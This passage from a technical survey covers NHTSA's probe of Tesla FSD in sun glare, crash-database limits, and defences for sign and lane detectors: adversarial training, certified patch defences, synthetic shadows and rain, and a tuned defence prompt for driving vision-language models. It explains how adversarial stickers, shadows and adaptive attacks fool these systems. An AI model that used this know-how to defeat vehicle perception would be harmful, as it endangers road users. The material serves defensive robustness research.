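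Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the feature the next day. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare, according to the NHTSA document that closed the preliminary stage. The term appears to mean that the network works on raw sensor data instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail that processing discards, but it cannot recover detail where the sun has saturated the sensor. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that use it.

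### What NHTSA still wants to know

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility and warn the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognize. It also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Both changes seem to make the warning easier to miss, though they might also reduce the number of alerts that drivers learn to ignore.

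Another question concerns a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to changes in degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the document's argument can't be determined from the title alone. Outsiders can check little of this. The trucking magazine Land Line, in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the inquiry were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

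NHTSA also asked whether Tesla's public statements were accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Such statements may lead drivers to pay less attention. Sun glare is a problem even for attentive drivers, because it may blind them as well as the camera.

The letter connects the two inquiries with questions about what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. In an invented example, a car meets 100 real obstacles and 100,000 harmless shadows. With a low threshold for braking, it might respond to 99 of the obstacles and 100 of the shadows. With a higher threshold, it might respond to 97 obstacles and 10 shadows. Complaints about phantom braking would fall by 90 percent, but the car would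 miss two more obstacles. Nobody has shown that Tesla's updates had this effect, but because the trade-off exists, fewer complaints about braking do not by themselves prove that a car has become safer.

Glare is the main overlap between this inquiry and the research on cameras and lane lines. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary rain and darkness, on the grounds that wipers and headlights can deal with them. It therefore doesn't directly cover reflections from wet asphalt, nor does it include shadows. The reported failures mostly involve vehicles and people in the car's path, not lane lines.

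Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In mid-September, the article *FSD et conducteurs endormis* on the French-language site Tesla Mag still described the analysis as under way. The analysis could lead to a recall or to no action.

### What crash databases can and cannot show

General crash databases cover all makes of car, but their designers had human drivers in mind, which makes them harder to use for comparing cameras with people. The US database of fatal crashes, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, has a field for whatever obscured the driver's vision. One of its codes combines reflected glare, bright sunlight and headlights, and another combines rain, snow, fog, smoke, sand and dust. Separate fields describe the weather and whether the road surface was wet.

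Police in Great Britain record injury crashes in a system called STATS19, including whether the road surface was wet or damp. For many years, officers could also choose from a list of contributory factors, which had separate entries for dazzling sun and dazzling headlights. The entry closest to the problems described here was "inadequate or masked signs or road markings". A list of "road safety factors" has since replaced the list of contributory factors.

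Neither system has a specific code for a shadow on the road. Officers use the glare codes when they believe light interfered with a person's vision, often because the driver said so. They would have no reason to use them if a lane detector followed a bright reflection while the driver could see well. A wet-road code is also ambiguous, because water can make tyres slide as well as hide lane lines.

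These records therefore show that glare and rain trouble human drivers too, but not whether camera-based systems handle them better or worse. A fair comparison would require crashes per mile in glare for both human drivers and those systems. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD, with its other assistance features and by hand, but not for a breakdown by visibility. The nine crashes are not a reliable total either, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

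### Attacks on public roads

There is no well-known case of someone using adversarial stickers or a road patch to cause harm on a public road. The published demonstrations came from researchers, and NHTSA did not attribute any incident to tampering in its summaries of the two Tesla inquiries.

A lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. A driver who brakes for a stop sign may never learn that the car had missed it. To identify an attack after a crash, police would have to notice the stickers before someone removed them, suspect a connection and obtain the car's camera data. Stickers and graffiti are common on signs, so their presence alone would prove little. A successful attack could easily be recorded as driver error.

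People have interfered with automated cars in simpler ways. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which took no optimization or access to a neural network. Someone who wants to cause a crash can also pull down a stop sign, which endangers all drivers, not just those whose cars use a particular detector. The lack of known sticker attacks may therefore reflect what attackers find useful more than how well cars would resist stickers.

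## Adversarial training against stickers and shadows

*Adversarial training* changes the recognition network itself, whereas image filters, tracking and stored maps leave it as it is. Throughout training, developers alter images to fool the network and correct its errors on them.

### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one problem nested inside another:

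minimize over θ:  E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x is a training image and y is its correct label. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of them. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change to each image. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding a network for which even that change does little harm.

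Suppose S contained only three changes to a picture of a stop sign, and the model's probability of "stop" was 90 percent after the first, 60 percent after the second and 20 percent after the third. The losses would be 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. Adversarial training would adjust the model to reduce the loss of 1.61, and would not use the other two until one of them became the largest.

In practice S contains far too many changes to try them all. For colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues let every colour value move by at most ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One training step then goes as follows:

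1. The program takes a batch of images and gives each a random change within the limit.
2. It computes how the loss would respond to each colour value, and moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. It cuts back any value that has gone past the limit of 8.
3. It repeats the second step until it has made seven moves.
4. It computes how the loss on the altered images depends on θ, and adjusts θ slightly to lower it.

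The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed. Steps 2 and 3 are called *projected gradient descent* (PGD), where "projected" refers to the cutting back. Each move takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with seven moves takes roughly eight times as long.

PGD does not always find the worst change, but when Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were all very similar. This suggests that other methods that follow the gradient would not do much better. Training with a weaker attack can leave the network unprotected. When they trained with a single large move and a high limit on the size of the change, the network adapted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

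Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten everyday categories, classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly and 45.8 percent under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2 percent on unaltered images. Small networks did worse, and some gave the same answer for every image. Network size matters in a car because its computer has to run the network many times a second.

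### Why a sticker falls outside the training

This kind of training uses only changes in S, which does not include stickers. If a white sticker covers red paint with a green value of 30, that value rises to 255. This is a change of 225, but the training allowed changes of at most 8. The limit applies to each value separately, so the sticker exceeds it even though most of the image stays the same.

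Raising ε, the limit on how much each pixel value can change, to cover the sticker does not work either. Once every value can move by half the scale, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no network could classify. Training fails well before that point. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tried larger values of ε on LISA-CNN, the small classifier of US signs from the first sticker experiments. They had to raise ε in stages to reach 16, and at 32, accuracy on unaltered signs of all types fell to 66 percent.

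They then computed RP2-style stickers against each network, on 40 images of stop signs. The ordinary network classified 25 percent of them correctly, and the best of the networks trained against small changes classified 42.5 percent correctly. The training helped more against small changes to every pixel (ε = 8), the kind of attack it was designed for. Under that attack, the same network classified 87 percent of signs correctly, compared with 25 percent for the ordinary one.

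### Training against the worst-placed rectangle

Wu and colleagues therefore replaced S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Their attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere on the image and can change the pixels inside it a great deal. They argue that physical attacks vary in shape and position but must stay small to avoid suspicion. On the 32-by-32-pixel sign images, the best rectangle was a 7-by-7 square, about 5 percent of the area.

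Searching over every position and pattern together would take too long, so the program chooses the position first. It slides a plain grey square across the image in steps of two pixels and records where the square raises the loss most. It then fixes the square there and runs PGD on the pixels inside it to find the pattern. A faster version uses the gradient to pick the 10 most promising positions and tries only those. The network then trains on the resulting images as before.

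The table shows the share of signs each network classified correctly. Both rectangle versions used 50 PGD moves.

| Training | All signs, unaltered | Stop signs with stickers | All signs, small changes to every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Against small changes | 97.0% | 42.5% | 86.8% |
| Against rectangles, full search | 92.9% | 88.5% | 42.8% |
| Against rectangles, fast search | 95.6% | 81.5% | 46.9% |

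With 30 moves instead of 50, the full search did slightly better on stickers, at 90.5 percent. That is a large gain over 25 percent, against an attacker with full access to the trained network. But with 20 moves the figure was 79 percent, and Wu and colleagues chose the best setting by its results on these same 40 signs. With so few signs, chance alone could shift a figure of 90 percent by about nine points. The stickers were also digital, and the attacker could change their colours but had to keep the layout of the original RP2 attack. Wu and colleagues point out that real stickers would be harder to get right because they have to work from many viewpoints.

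In ordinary traffic, the loss of accuracy on unaltered signs matters more than the attack. In the 30-move version, errors on these signs rose from 1.3 to 7.5 percent with the full search and to 4.2 percent with the fast one. If the sticker results held for every type of sign, rectangle training would reduce total errors only where attackers had altered more than about 5 to 9 percent of signs, and no road comes near that. The case for the method therefore depends on some errors being worse than others, as missing a stop sign is worse than misreading a parking sign. The trained networks still recognized all 40 unaltered stop signs.

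Wu and colleagues give no training times, but their procedure adds time by running the network repeatedly on each image. The full search runs it on up to 256 positions before the 30 to 50 PGD steps begin, and the fast search runs it on 10. This extra work is finished before the car is sold, so on the road the trained network is as fast as an ordinary one.

### Patches on detectors

These networks were classifiers that received a cropped sign, the same limitation that started the dispute over the first stickers. Work on protecting detectors has mostly used pictures of people. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94 types of patch that hide a person. It measured *average precision*, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

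Patches lowered the average score to 30.7. Ad-YOLO, one of the defences, uses adversarial training and raised the average to 63.1. Its training alternates between optimizing the patch and optimizing the detector, which learns to find patches as well as people. Most of the other defences clean the image before the detector receives it. The best of them, NutNet, uses a generative model to pick out regions that do not look like normal images, and it raised the average to 76.5.

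Zheng and colleagues also retrained three defences on their own large collection of patches, then tested them on two types of patch that were not in it.

| Defence | How it works | Score on five types in the collection | Scores on two new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO | Detector trained to find patches | 71 to 79 | 22 and 38 |
| SAC | Separate network masks out suspicious regions | 71 to 77 | 71 and 64 |
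| NAPGuard | Separate detector finds and removes patches | 85 to 86 | 73 and 71 |

Ad-YOLO did much worse on unfamiliar patches, even after training on a wide variety, while the other two lost less. But SAC had scored only 4 and 34 on the new types before retraining, so a defence can also gain a lot from broader training data.

An attacker who knows how a defence works can do better still with an *adaptive attack*, which is computed against the whole defended system. Without such a test, a good score may only mean that the attack wasn't designed to beat the defence. When Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, SAC failed easily. So did a defence that smooths out areas of abrupt pixel changes, because the attacker could add smoothness to the objective and compute a smoother patch. A defence called PAD held up well, which they attribute to its large segmentation model making useful gradients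 hard to compute. But a harmful patch may exist even when an attack struggles to find one, as the transfer tests on the lane detector PolyLaneNet showed. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 400 metres.

There is little recent evidence on sign detectors. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tests the defences SAC, NAPGuard and NutNet on a YOLO v5 sign detector, against false signs designed with an image generator. NAPGuard seemed to protect least, but the detector still found 97 percent of genuine signs when using it. Another kind of defence, which checks whether the content of an image fits the label it received, caught the false signs without text but missed those with text.

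Removing patches is risky on road signs because a sign, like a patch, is a small, bright, high-contrast shape meant to attract attention. In photographs of real printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook the people for patches and removed them. If it removed a stop sign in the same way, the detector would miss the sign, as the attacker intended.

None of these scores measures how often an attack succeeds over a whole approach to a sign, and for a car that remembers signs, that rate can be very different. In the earlier model, the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. If training lowers a hiding attack's success rate from 95 to 80 percent per chance, the share of drives on which the sign stays hidden falls from 36 percent to about 1 percent. Real frames are far from independent, so the benefit would be smaller. Against an appearing attack, lowering the success rate from 5 to 1 percent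 per chance would still leave a false sign on 18 percent of drives.

### Training against shadows

Finding a harmful shadow for a sign takes about 100 queries per image, and adversarial training would have to repeat this search for every image in every round. Zhong and colleagues, who devised the shadow attack, considered this too slow, so they instead added a shadow with random position and darkness to each training image. Because these shadows do not depend on the network, the method is data augmentation, though they call it a modified form of adversarial training.

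Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, kept the random shadows and gave the network a fourth image channel in addition to red, green and blue. This channel is an *adaptive-threshold map*, a black and white picture of the sign. A pixel in the map is white if it is brighter than a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block around it, and black otherwise.

In the brightness model, a pixel that is brighter than its neighbours in the sun stays brighter in the shade, so the map should stay nearly the same inside the shadow and change mainly along its edge. A second version of the defence used a map of detected edges instead.

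The table gives the results for a shadow that leaves 43 percent of the lightness. The last column is the share of images for which the search found no shadow that caused an error.

| Signs | Training | Accuracy, unaltered signs | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Ordinary | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| US | Random shadows | 99.6% | 40.9% |
| German | Ordinary | 99.0% | 9.5% |
| German | Random shadows | 98.9% | 25.6% |
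| German | Random shadows and threshold map | about 98% | 76.6% |
| German | Random shadows and edge map | 98% | 78.0% |

Training on random shadows barely reduced clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded on 59 percent of the US signs and 74 percent of the German ones. It needed about 850 queries on average for a US sign, up from 91. Training on typical shadows differs from training on the worst one because the network can learn to handle most shadows and still fail on a few that a search can find.

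The threshold map brought a much larger improvement but lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Even with very dark shadows that left only 20 percent of the lightness, the attack failed on 73.8 percent of images. Some of the gain may come from other parts of the training, which also included rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the signs.

In both cases the researchers reran the shadow search on the retrained networks. The search queries the defended network to find shadows that work on it, so the attacker could adapt to some extent. But Wang, Mayor and colleagues used the published search unchanged and did not design an attack around the map. Such an attack might place the shadow's edge where a false line in the map would do the most harm, or use shadows with more corners, which had already worked better than triangles on undefended networks.

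They acknowledge that their defence partly relies on *gradient masking*. Because each pixel of the map is either black or white, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the map unchanged, so an attacker who follows gradients gets no guidance from it. The images that fool the model still exist, but they are harder to find this way. Gradient masking can't explain the result against shadows, since particle swarm optimization uses no gradients, but it would make the defence look stronger than it is in tests with gradient-based attacks. Wang, Mayor and colleagues call their accuracy under attack too low for a critical task such as sign recognition.

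### What a certificate adds

Every figure so far describes attacks that somebody tried. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the classifier's answer for a given image. Yan and Yin describe the best-known type, *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee covers small changes spread over the image, measured by their total size. At typical settings, a sticker would exceed that size many times over, so stickers need a different certificate.

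PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, certifies images by covering parts of them. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, assuming a single square patch that covers 2.4 percent of the image. The defence uses 36 square masks, large enough and close enough together that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. It certifies a clean image if the classifier gives the right answer under each mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all.

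Suppose someone puts a patch on a certified sign. When a mask hides the patch, the image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier answers correctly. Adding any second mask does not change that answer. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong answer, but the answer becomes correct when the program adds the mask that hides the patch. A wrong answer therefore changes under at least one second mask. If the first masks disagree, the program accepts a minority answer only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise keeps the majority answer. Either way, it outputs the correct label. This holds whatever the patch looks like and however the attacker computed it, so an adaptive attack cannot defeat the defense.

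Masking is hard to use as a defence for traffic signs, because a mask can hide the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. With an ordinarily trained network, Saxena and colleagues could certify at most 4.8 percent of the images. With a smaller network, they could certify none of the 651 speed limit signs. Training on images with pairs of masks already in place raised the best result to 60.0 percent. The defended network classified 93.7 percent of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 99.2 percent for an ordinary network without the defence. It also needs up to 666 runs per image, which at 20 frames per second is more than 13,000 runs a second for one sign.

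When Saxena and colleagues added computed patches, the defended network classified 85.7 percent of images correctly. They had computed the patches against the network without its masks, so an attacker who accounted for the masks might do better. The certificate guarantees that accuracy can't fall below 60.0 percent for any single patch of the assumed size, and adversarial training provides no such guarantee. But the certificate doesn't cover a larger patch or more than one, and the original RP2 attack used several stickers. The tests were also digital and used a classifier.

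Certified defences exist for detectors too. Zheng and colleagues tested two of them on pictures of people with a single patch. With YOLO v3, the certified defences scored about 69, while NutNet and PAD, which offer no guarantee, scored about 87. Choosing a certified defence would mean giving up performance against known patches for protection against unknown ones.

### Lane detectors

Research on attacks against lane detection has concentrated on defences other than adversarial training, such as image filters and tracking. Adversarial training would be harder for lanes than for signs because it requires finding the worst attack on each training example (the inner maximum). For a sign, the program searches for the worst change to one image, whereas for a lane it would have to simulate a drive in every round of the search, as the road-patch search did thousands of times. Doing that for every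 training example is infeasible.

Training against single frames would take much less computation, but patches computed for single frames worked much less well in the simulated drives. Training on them would expose the network only to a weak attack, as happened when Mądry and colleagues trained a network on a single large move.

Sunlit strips might be easier to train against than stickers, since four numbers (length, width, angle and sideways distance) describe each one. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* attributes the failure to the step that removes shadows before lane detection. If that is right, developers would have to include that step in the training or repair it separately. A network that learns to ignore bright strips inside a shadow may also ignore real lane paint there. A sign with stickers on it still shows the correct answer, but the network may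 need other evidence, such as the position of the opposite line, to tell a strip of sunlight from lane paint.

### Does robustness to one attack carry over to another?

Protection from adversarial training carries over fairly well to attacks of the same general kind. Wu and colleagues trained a network on images with one adversarial square covering about 5 percent of the image, and it also resisted the several small stickers used in the RP2 attack. They then tested a different attack, a patch designed to work on any sign. With a patch covering 10 percent of the image, the adversarially trained network classified 88 percent of signs correctly, compared with 59 percent for an ordinary network. At 25 percent of the image, the figures were 59 and 22 percent. The protection weakens as the patch grows, but it extends to patches larger than the square used in training.

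Training against small changes helped only a little with stickers, and rectangle training helped only a little with small changes. When Wu and colleagues doubled the small changes to ε = 16, the rectangle-trained networks got 6 or 7 percent of signs right, barely more than the ordinary network's 5 percent. Training against one kind of attack can even make a network more vulnerable to another. In their face recognition experiments, a patch covered 5 percent of each image. An ordinary network got 81 percent of these images right, but the network trained against small changes got only 48 percent.

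Training against stickers would probably give a network only slight protection from shadows, though this is still an open question. A shadow can darken half a sign without changing its colours much, whereas the training rectangle covers a twentieth of the image and can take any colour. Both are confined to part of the sign, but they have little else in common.

A manufacturer could put stickers, shadows and small changes into S together, and the inner search would then use whichever did the most harm. Each addition would need its own search, and the network would have to handle a wider range of altered images, which would probably further reduce its accuracy on unaltered ones. The attacker still chooses last, so anyone who learns what the training covered can look for something it left out. Of these methods, only the certificates limit what they might find.

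## Data augmentation with synthetic shadows, rain and reflections

Adversarial training spends most of its computing time looking for the most harmful change to each image. *Data augmentation* skips this search. A program alters the training images at random, for instance by darkening part of the road or adding rain, and the network trains on the altered copies with the original labels. In the formula for adversarial training, the inner maximum becomes an average:

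minimize over θ:  E [ average over t in T of L(θ, t(x), y) ]

Here T is a collection of plausible alterations and t is one of them, such as a particular shadow.

Suppose that 99 of every 100 shadows in T give a loss of 0.1 on some image and the remaining one gives a loss of 4. Adversarial training would try to reduce the loss of 4, while augmentation tries to reduce the average, 0.14, and draws the harmful shadow for that image about once in 100 passes through the training images. If training lasts 50 passes, there is a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the network never sees that shadow on that image.

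The average is a sensible target for everyday driving, because nobody chose the shadows on an ordinary road to cause an error. But the result depends on how closely T resembles real roads.

### One shadow, pixel by pixel

The simplest synthetic shadow multiplies the pixel values in part of an image by a factor below 1. *ShadowCast* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with aerial photographs, drawing the factor at random between 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows the effect of a factor of 0.5 on a row of six made-up pixels across a lane line, with values on a scale from 0 to 255. The edge of the shadow runs down the middle of the paint.

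| | Asphalt | Asphalt | Paint | Paint | Asphalt | Asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 90 | 90 | 200 | 200 | 90 | 90 |
| Factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered value | 45 | 45 | 100 | 200 | 90 | 90 |
| Label (1 = lane line) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a shadow to an image doesn't change the lane label, because the shadow affects the light on the road and not the position of the paint. Labels for detectors that output points or curves keep the same coordinates too, so nobody has to label the altered image again.

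The altered row is harder to read than the original. The shaded paint, at 100, is almost as dark as the sunlit asphalt, at 90. The shadow also creates a brightness difference of 100 within the paint, nearly as large as the difference of 110 between sunlit paint and asphalt. A network that labels only the brightest pixel as lane line gets the third pixel wrong, and the training step shifts the network toward comparing each pixel with its neighbours.

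Image files store brightness on a curved scale, so halving a stored value reduces the light it represents to roughly a fifth. Real shadows are often darker than that. A developer who copied the range of 0.5 to 0.8 for road images would never train the network on a shadow as dark as the average one Zhong and colleagues measured for their attack on signs.

### From brightness changes to rendered light

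The least realistic method changes the brightness and contrast of the whole image, replacing each pixel value x with a·x + b for random a and b. This imitates dusk or a badly exposed picture, but it adds no new edges to the road. In *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection*, Lian, Huynh and colleagues (2025) review such methods and conclude that generic changes often don't improve lane detection enough in complex conditions. They also describe a 2023 method that overlays random shadows, bright spots and blocks on lane images.

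According to *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), developers often paste a standard picture of a sign onto a background, then vary its angle, size and colour and add blur. A model can also learn lighting changes from real photographs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained a model to turn dark images into bright ones, using the ten most common sign types in the German GTSRB collection. Ordinary classifiers got about 50 percent of the test images right, and those trained with the brightness model did 10 to 20 percent better.

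Dark polygons in random places are slightly more realistic, because they create local edges. Yoon and colleagues compared them with other synthetic shadows on a task in which a network labels every pixel of an aerial photograph as building, tree, road and so on. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas. On one dataset, it rose from 77.5 percent without synthetic shadows to 78.4 percent with random polygons. Another common method, PlasmaShadow, lowered it to 77.0 percent. The test used the dataset's ordinary images, so a poorly chosen augmentation can evidently make a network less accurate in normal use.

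ShadowCast works out where shadows could fall. It finds buildings and trees from the labels, checks on which side of them the ground is darkest, and shifts their outlines in that direction. This takes about 17 milliseconds per image. With these more realistic shadows, the score on the same collection was 78.5 percent, hardly better than with random polygons. They helped noticeably on another collection, where the score was 44.9 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for random polygons.

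The same trick is harder to use in a car's camera image, where a shadow's shape depends on the height and distance of the object that casts it. A physically based program needs a three-dimensional model of the scene, which lets it blur the shadow's edge according to the distance from the object and add the bluish tint of light from the sky.

Simulating wet roads requires the mirror term from the brightness model. If standing water reflects a patch of sky with a brightness of 0.5, the mirror shares given earlier for a camera 1.3 metres above the road reduce the contrast between paint and asphalt from 0.67 to 0.49 at 5 metres, 0.38 at 10 metres and 0.29 at 30 metres. A program that adds the same glare at every distance would make distant lines too clear or nearby ones too faint.

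Many rain effects leave out reflections. *TigAug* (2025), a tool for testing traffic light detectors, adds rain, fog and lens flare to real driving images with simple image-editing operations. Drawing raindrops over a picture doesn't make the road look wet, so a lane detector trained on such images would not learn to handle the kind of reflections that caused the largest losses on the Austrian test track.

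### Simulated scenes and generated weather

A driving simulator such as CARLA handles the geometry of shadows and reflections automatically and supplies exact labels, but its images still look different from photographs. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) measured how much this difference affects the detection of objects such as cars and pedestrians. They trained a detector on clear-weather photographs plus various kinds of artificial bad weather, then tested it on real photographs from ACDC, a collection that includes fog, rain, snow and night.

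When trained with raw images from the CARLA simulator, the detector had an average precision of 29.9. Simple augmentation, such as colour shifts, blur and overlays, raised it to 32.5. The best artificial images, which gave 33.0, were real photographs converted to bad weather by a network that had learned the conversion from simulated pairs of clear and bad-weather scenes. Real bad-weather photographs gave 36.4.

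The researchers also tested a network that labels each pixel. The table shows its overlap scores on real photographs, averaged over ten training runs.

| Added to the clear-weather photographs | Rain | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 57.8% | 78.6% |
| Simple augmentation | 79.5% | 60.6% | 78.2% |
| Simple augmentation, simulated and generated images | 79.0% | 60.5% | 81.7% |
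| Real bad-weather photographs | 82.4% | 62.1% | 78.8% |

The elaborate mixture did slightly worse than simple augmentation in rain and at night. Its largest advantage was in clear weather, which suggests that it improved the network's general performance more than its handling of rain. In rain, the real photographs helped more than four times as much as either kind of artificial data.

*Diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce more convincing weather but can change the scene. When Lian and colleagues used one to fill in missing parts of the road, it sometimes invented lane markings, even though their instructions listed lane markings as something to avoid. If the model adds a line without a label, the detector is trained to ignore painted lines, and if it erases a line but the label remains, the detector is trained to report lines that aren't visible.

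*HG-Lane* addresses this problem by fixing the outlines before generating the weather. The program extracts the edges from a normal CULane photograph and adds the labelled lane lines only where the photograph has pixels of a suitable colour, so that dashed lines stay dashed. A diffusion model then follows these outlines to create a picture with rain, fog or snow. A second pass adjusts the colours for night and dusk. The original labels remain at least approximately valid, though the researchers acknowledge that the method may bias where lines appear.

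The table shows the F1-scores of the lane detector CLRNet, which was trained on three sets of images and tested on normal photographs and on generated rain and night scenes.

| Training images | Normal | Generated rain | Generated night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 normal | 83.0% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| 21,000 normal | 87.3% | 71.5% | 62.7% |
| 3,500 normal, 17,500 generated | 91.6% | 85.3% | 91.6% |

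Training on the generated images raised all three scores, including the one for normal photographs. But the same generator produced the training and test images for rain and night, so the detector may have learned the generator's style as well as what rain and night look like.

A test on 200 real photographs for each condition supports this suspicion for rain. The score rose 2.8 points, from 74.8 to 77.6 percent, compared with about 14 points on generated rain. With so few photographs, part of that gain may be chance. The night score rose much more, from 22.5 to 60.0 percent, but it started unusually low. In *GFSR*'s comparison, CLRNet scores about 75 percent on CULane's own night images, so a manufacturer that already trains on night driving should expect to gain less.

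These scores also count a predicted line as correct when it overlaps the true line by only half. When the researchers required 75 percent overlap, the score over all the real bad-weather photographs rose only from 21.6 to 27.5 percent. Many of the lines counted as found are therefore not placed very precisely, which matters if a car steers by them.

### Pasting in the detector's mistakes

In all these methods, the choice of alterations has nothing to do with what a particular detector gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues made that connection for LanEvil++, their benchmark of simulated shadows, reflections and other illusions. Their method for lane detectors, *Attention Area Mixing++* (AAM++), cuts pieces out of images that the detector handled badly and pastes them into other training images:

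1. The program selects *hard examples*, which are images with accuracy below the average for the dataset.
2. For each one, it uses gradients to compute an attention map, an estimate of how strongly each part of the image influenced the detector. It blurs the map slightly.
3. It marks areas above 0.6 on the map as high-attention and areas at or below 0.4 as low-attention, and discards very small ones.
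4. It compares these areas with the true lane lines and cuts out a rectangle around each area that overlaps them too little.
5. It blends a randomly chosen rectangle into each training image. High-attention rectangles go into low-attention places, and low-attention rectangles go into high-attention places.

When a high-attention area contains no lane line, something in it misled the detector, such as a strip of sunlight between the shadows of two rails. The program pastes that strip onto bare asphalt in another image, where the label still marks no line, so the detector is trained to ignore it.

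Under the published formula, the low-attention rectangles contain background that the detector correctly ignored. Pasting one over an area the detector relies on probably hides part of a lane line, as a parked car would, so the detector has to infer the line from what remains visible.

AAM++ lies between augmentation and adversarial training. It uses the detector's own errors, but it does not compute a new pattern to cause them.

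Zhang and colleagues report that AAM++ raised accuracy under illusions by an average of 4.23 points for two detectors, LaneATT and UFLD. None of the alternatives, which included erasing random squares, changing colours and blending pairs of images, raised it by more than 1.5 points. The 2024 version used only high-attention rectangles and raised accuracy by 3.76 points, so the low-attention ones seem to add about half a point.

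In the 2024 tests, adversarial training against small pixel changes lowered accuracy by 1.45 points. Training a network on worst-case invisible noise evidently does not make it robust to shadows, such as those cast by a fence.

The gain of 4.23 points is nearly as large as the average loss that illusions had caused in these two detectors, 4.88 points. But it doesn't show that AAM++ removed most of the illusions' effect, because extra variety in training could also have raised accuracy on images without illusions. The main article doesn't report AAM++'s accuracy on those images.

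When the researchers varied the method's settings, LaneATT's accuracy stayed between 89.0 and 89.8 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the main test, where LaneATT without AAM++ reached only 78.9 percent even on images with no illusion. Because the article does not explain the difference, the settings test shows that the exact thresholds matter little, but it does not establish how accurate the trained detector is.

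### A tuned prompt for language models

For vision-language models, the researchers added *Prompt Adversarial Tuning++* (PAT++), which leaves the model's own numbers alone and looks for a piece of text to put in front of every question. With this *defence prompt* written as p, the search solves

minimize over p:  α · L(ordinary) + (1 − α) · L(hard)

On ordinary examples, the loss is low if the model still gives the expected answer with the prompt in place. On hard examples, it is low if the model is likely to output the fixed sentence "I will focus on the factors affecting the road". The weight α is 0.6.

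Suppose one prompt gives the expected answer a probability of 80 percent and the fixed sentence 50 percent. Its losses of 0.22 and 0.69 combine to 0.41. Another prompt gives the expected answer 50 percent and the fixed sentence 90 percent, for a combined loss of 0.46. The search selects the first prompt because the second interferes too much with ordinary answers.

The weak point is the hard-example loss, because it doesn't measure whether the model answers the question about the road correctly. It rewards the model for saying it will pay attention, which is meant to lead to better answers. Zhang and colleagues show one case where the answer did improve. Tyre marks had misled DriveLM, but it recognized the lane markings once it had the prompt.

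Together, PAT++ and AAM++ raised the score that ChatGPT gave the models' answers by 3.82 points, compared with an average of 1.93 for other methods. But illusions had lowered the scores of the two tested models, DriveLM and Dolphins, by only 2.38 and 1.39 points. The defended models must therefore score higher on average with illusions than the undefended ones did without them. Part of the gain must come from something other than resistance to illusions, perhaps answers that match the expected wording more closely.

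LanEvil++ also has no separate training clips for language models, and the main article does not include the source of the hard examples for PAT++. If they came from the test clips, the reported gain is probably too high.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

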